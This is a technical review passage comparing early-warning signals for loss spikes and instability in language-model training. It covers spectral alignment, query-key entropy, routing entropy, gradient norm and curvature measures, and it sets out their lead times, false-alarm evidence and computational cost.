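Data alone can't explain the spikes in *K2-Horizon*. Its 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off brief spikes only postponed the next spike. Perhaps a batch causes a spike only when the model is already close to instability, which a curvature monitor is meant to detect.

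### Spectral alignment

Other warning signals come from individual layers. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the cosine of the angle between each input to a layer and the direction that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. In a healthy layer, the cosine is positive for some inputs and negative for others. If nearly all the cosines have the same sign, the layer is pushing different inputs in the same direction, and the researchers argue that its weights will keep growing. Their proof covers a simple network without attention and relies on several approximations.

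They tested the measure on two failures that they caused on purpose:

- **Low-precision attention.** A 12-layer GPT-2 model failed around step 11,000. The average cosine in one layer had fallen below −0.2 by step 6,671, about 4,300 steps earlier. The largest singular value of that layer's weights looked abnormal only from about step 8,000.
- **High learning rate.** A model with 500 million parameters failed around step 647. The average cosine had reached about −0.2 by step 76, about 570 steps earlier.

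In the matching stable runs, the average stayed near zero. Finding the most amplified direction takes a few power iterations on one weight matrix, far less computation than a Hessian-vector product through the whole network.

There is little evidence on false alarms, with only one stable run for each failure. Qiu and colleagues chose which layers to examine after noticing that those layers' weights had grown abnormally. In a live run nobody knows which layer will fail, so a monitor would have to follow many layers, and each added layer raises the chance of a false alarm.

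### Monitors for attention and routing

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, designed separate monitors for two parts of a model. The attention monitor follows the product of the query and key weight matrices, which determines the attention scores:

1. Compute how much the product has changed over the last 500 steps.
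2. Find the singular values of that change, square them and divide by their total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. Compute e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy.

The result is roughly the number of directions in which the product is changing. With four equal shares it is 4, and with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is about 1.2. Faulty attention gradients push the weights in the same few directions at every step, so the number should fall.

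Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately reduced the precision of the attention gradients. With the most severe of these faults, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. About 4,000 steps earlier, at step 15,000, the attention monitor was about 13 percent below its value in a healthy run, while the loss and the gradient norm were still falling.

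The monitored value can also be low in normal training, so it has to be compared with a healthy run, but nobody trains a second copy of a very large model for that purpose. It is also unclear how large a deviation should trigger a warning. With the mildest fault, the value was 9.9 percent below that of the healthy run at step 35,000, but Huang and colleagues report no upturn in the loss. The deviation could be an early warning of a later failure or a false alarm.

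The computation is small. For a matrix of size 4,000, it took 0.12 seconds on one accelerator chip, so processing a thousand attention heads would take about two minutes every 500 steps. The monitor also has to keep a copy of the old weights.

The second monitor, routing entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads each token's routing probabilities over its experts. It fell in runs with high learning rates but later recovered in several of them, so a drop alone is not a reliable alarm. It is mainly useful for locating faults. At step 15,000 of the run with faulty attention, routing entropy was within 0.6 percent of normal, which pointed to attention as the source of the trouble. A curvature reading for the whole network can't locate a fault in this way.

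### Comparing the signals

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares monitors fairly by testing them on 100 failed training runs at a fixed false-alarm rate. The best monitor applies decision trees to statistics of the training curves and catches 41 percent of the failures, with a median lead time of 60 percent of the run's budget. This ranking excludes a monitor based on the measure that defined 38 of the failures.

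A simple rule that reacts to jumps in the loss catches 17 percent. If every alarm stopped its run, this rule would save 4 percent of the budget per failed run and waste 12 percent per healthy run. It would therefore save compute overall only if failed runs outnumbered healthy ones by more than three to one.

The next table adds the curvature measures. An empty cell means that the sources give no figure or evidence.

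| Signal | Quantity | Reported lead time | Evidence on false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, plain or preconditioned | Largest eigenvalue | 5 to about 215 steps in small networks | Healthy runs are often at the threshold | Several Hessian-vector products |
| Gradient-direction curvature | Rayleigh quotient along the gradient | About one step | None in one run, with a rule fitted to that run | One Hessian-vector product |
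| Gradient norm (*K2-Horizon*) | Length of the gradient | At most ten steps | Odds rise by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 per standard deviation | Almost none |
| Loss jumps (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) | Loss relative to its usual fluctuation | 8% of the budget | Wastes 12% of the budget per healthy run | Almost none |
| Output rounding error (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues) | Difference between 16-bit and 32-bit logits | | Stays low in stabilized runs, five seeds per method | Computing the last layer again in 32 bits |
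| Maximum attention score (Zhang and colleagues) | Largest score before conversion to probabilities | | Some stable runs exceed the threshold | Changing the attention program or recomputing scores |
| Spectral alignment (Qiu and colleagues) | Cosine between inputs and the most amplified direction | About 570 and 4,300 steps | One stable run per failure | A few power iterations per weight matrix |
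| Query-key entropy (Huang and colleagues) | Number of directions in which the product changes | About 4,000 steps | One healthy run | Seconds to minutes, plus a copy of old weights |
| Routing entropy (Huang and colleagues) | Spread of each token's routing probabilities | | Some drops recover | |

Training steps differ in size, which is one reason not to conclude from the table that spectral alignment warns hundreds of times earlier than the gradient norm. In the high-learning-rate test of spectral alignment, each step used 16,384 tokens, so the lead of 570 steps covered about 9 million tokens, fewer than the 34 million that the largest K2-Horizon model uses in a single step.

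The faults also develop at different speeds. Errors in low-precision attention build up over thousands of steps, so any monitor designed for them has plenty of time to detect them. A curvature instability can grow a millionfold in 20 steps if the sharpness is well above the threshold, in which case a signal that depends on this growth can't give much more than 20 steps of warning.

Studies also measure lead time to different end points. A rise of 0.06 that lasts one step can count as a spike in K2-Horizon, while Zhang and colleagues require a rise of 0.5 that lasts 600 steps. The same run could therefore have a lead time of ten steps under one definition and several hundred under the other, or not count as a failure.

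The long lead times for spectral alignment and query-key entropy come from experiments in which the researchers caused the failures themselves and judged the warnings by comparison with a healthy run. The K2 Team studied spikes that occurred spontaneously. Ranking the signals would require testing them all on the same runs.
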